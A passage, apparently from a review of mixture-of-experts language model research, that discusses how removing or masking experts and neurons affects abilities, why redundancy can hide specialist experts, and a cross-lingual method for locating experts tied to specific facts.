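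One of his results also shows that loss, the measure Engmann and colleagues and Salomone and colleagues mostly used, can be a misleading measure of damage. A version of Qwen3.6 with a random half of its experts had lower perplexity on code than the full model (4.82 compared with 5.38) but solved far fewer problems.

In *Less is MoE*, He, Zou and colleagues (2026) found that removing half of the experts in Qwen1.5-MoE by existing criteria destroyed the model's ability to solve mathematics problems and write code, even though mathematics problems were used to choose which experts to remove. Removing the least important half of the neurons inside each expert preserved much more of these abilities. They conclude that abilities are spread across experts but concentrated in a few neurons.

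He and colleagues also found that silencing 12 of about 1.35 million expert neurons cut accuracy on school mathematics from 35.9% to 0.8%, while accuracy on knowledge tests fell only from 59.8% to 56.7%. They suggest that the neurons help to keep long outputs stable rather than specialising in mathematics. Language models direct a lot of attention to the first token, which helps to maintain this stability, and silencing the 12 neurons cut that attention by about 70% in the middle layers. Writing out a solution takes many tokens, whereas the knowledge tests are multiple choice and need only one. A large drop on one kind of test can therefore reflect the test's format rather than its subject.

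### How redundancy can hide a specialist

An expert may also be a real specialist even if removing it alone has no visible effect. Suppose recalling a fact takes a total contribution of at least 1, and three experts each contribute 0.6. Removing any one leaves 1.2, so the model still answers correctly, but removing two leaves 0.6, and it fails. Testing the experts one at a time would therefore make all three look unimportant. *Redundancy Meets Synergy* (2026), a paper on choosing which experts to keep, warns that scoring experts separately can discard ones that look negligible alone but are indispensable in combination.

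Current models seem to have a lot of redundancy. *You Only Need 2/3 of the Chosen Experts* (2026) reports that running only about two thirds of the experts selected for each token preserves 98.8% of performance on average. In *UniPool*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) replaced the router with random selection in one layer from the deeper half of a model. Average accuracy on five tests fell by only 1.0 to 1.6 points in Qwen1.5-MoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, random selection leaves out any particular routed expert about 91% of the time. This makes it even harder to believe that masking a Standing Committee in one layer caused a collapse because its members were essential.

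Researchers can look for specialists despite redundancy by testing knowledge that a model holds only weakly. In *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) asked GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-30B-A3B the same factual questions in up to 42 languages. For each question that a model answered correctly in some languages and wrongly in others, they looked for experts with higher routing weights when the answer was correct. They excluded the first and last few layers, and experts that were prominent across many questions. This left an average of 20 experts per question in GLM-4.5-Air and 17 in Qwen3, out of about 6,000 in each model.

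They then masked those experts and asked again. The table shows the share of previously correct answers that became wrong.

| Experts masked | GLM-4.5-Air | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Those identified for the question | 48.0% | 35.5% |
| Those identified for a different question | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| The same number at random | 5.0% | 4.4% |

This is some of the best evidence that small groups of experts matter for specific content. Masking the experts identified for one question did little harm to the answers to another, so these experts were not simply needed for factual questions in general.

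However, the experts chosen for a question had substantial routing weight on it, while random experts, or those chosen for another question, may rarely run on it. A better control would be experts with the same routing weight on the question whose weight was no higher when the answer was correct than when it was wrong.

Masking also turned 3–4% of wrong answers into correct ones. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn take this as a sign that models can retrieve the same fact in another way, and that some experts whose removal did no harm may therefore have been important. Random masking produced about as many new correct answers, so the gains do not depend on removing the identified experts. Masking was much less effective on questions that a model originally answered correctly in over 80% of languages, which supports redundancy more directly. The method can't be used on facts that a model answers correctly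 in every language, which are probably the ones it stores most redundantly.
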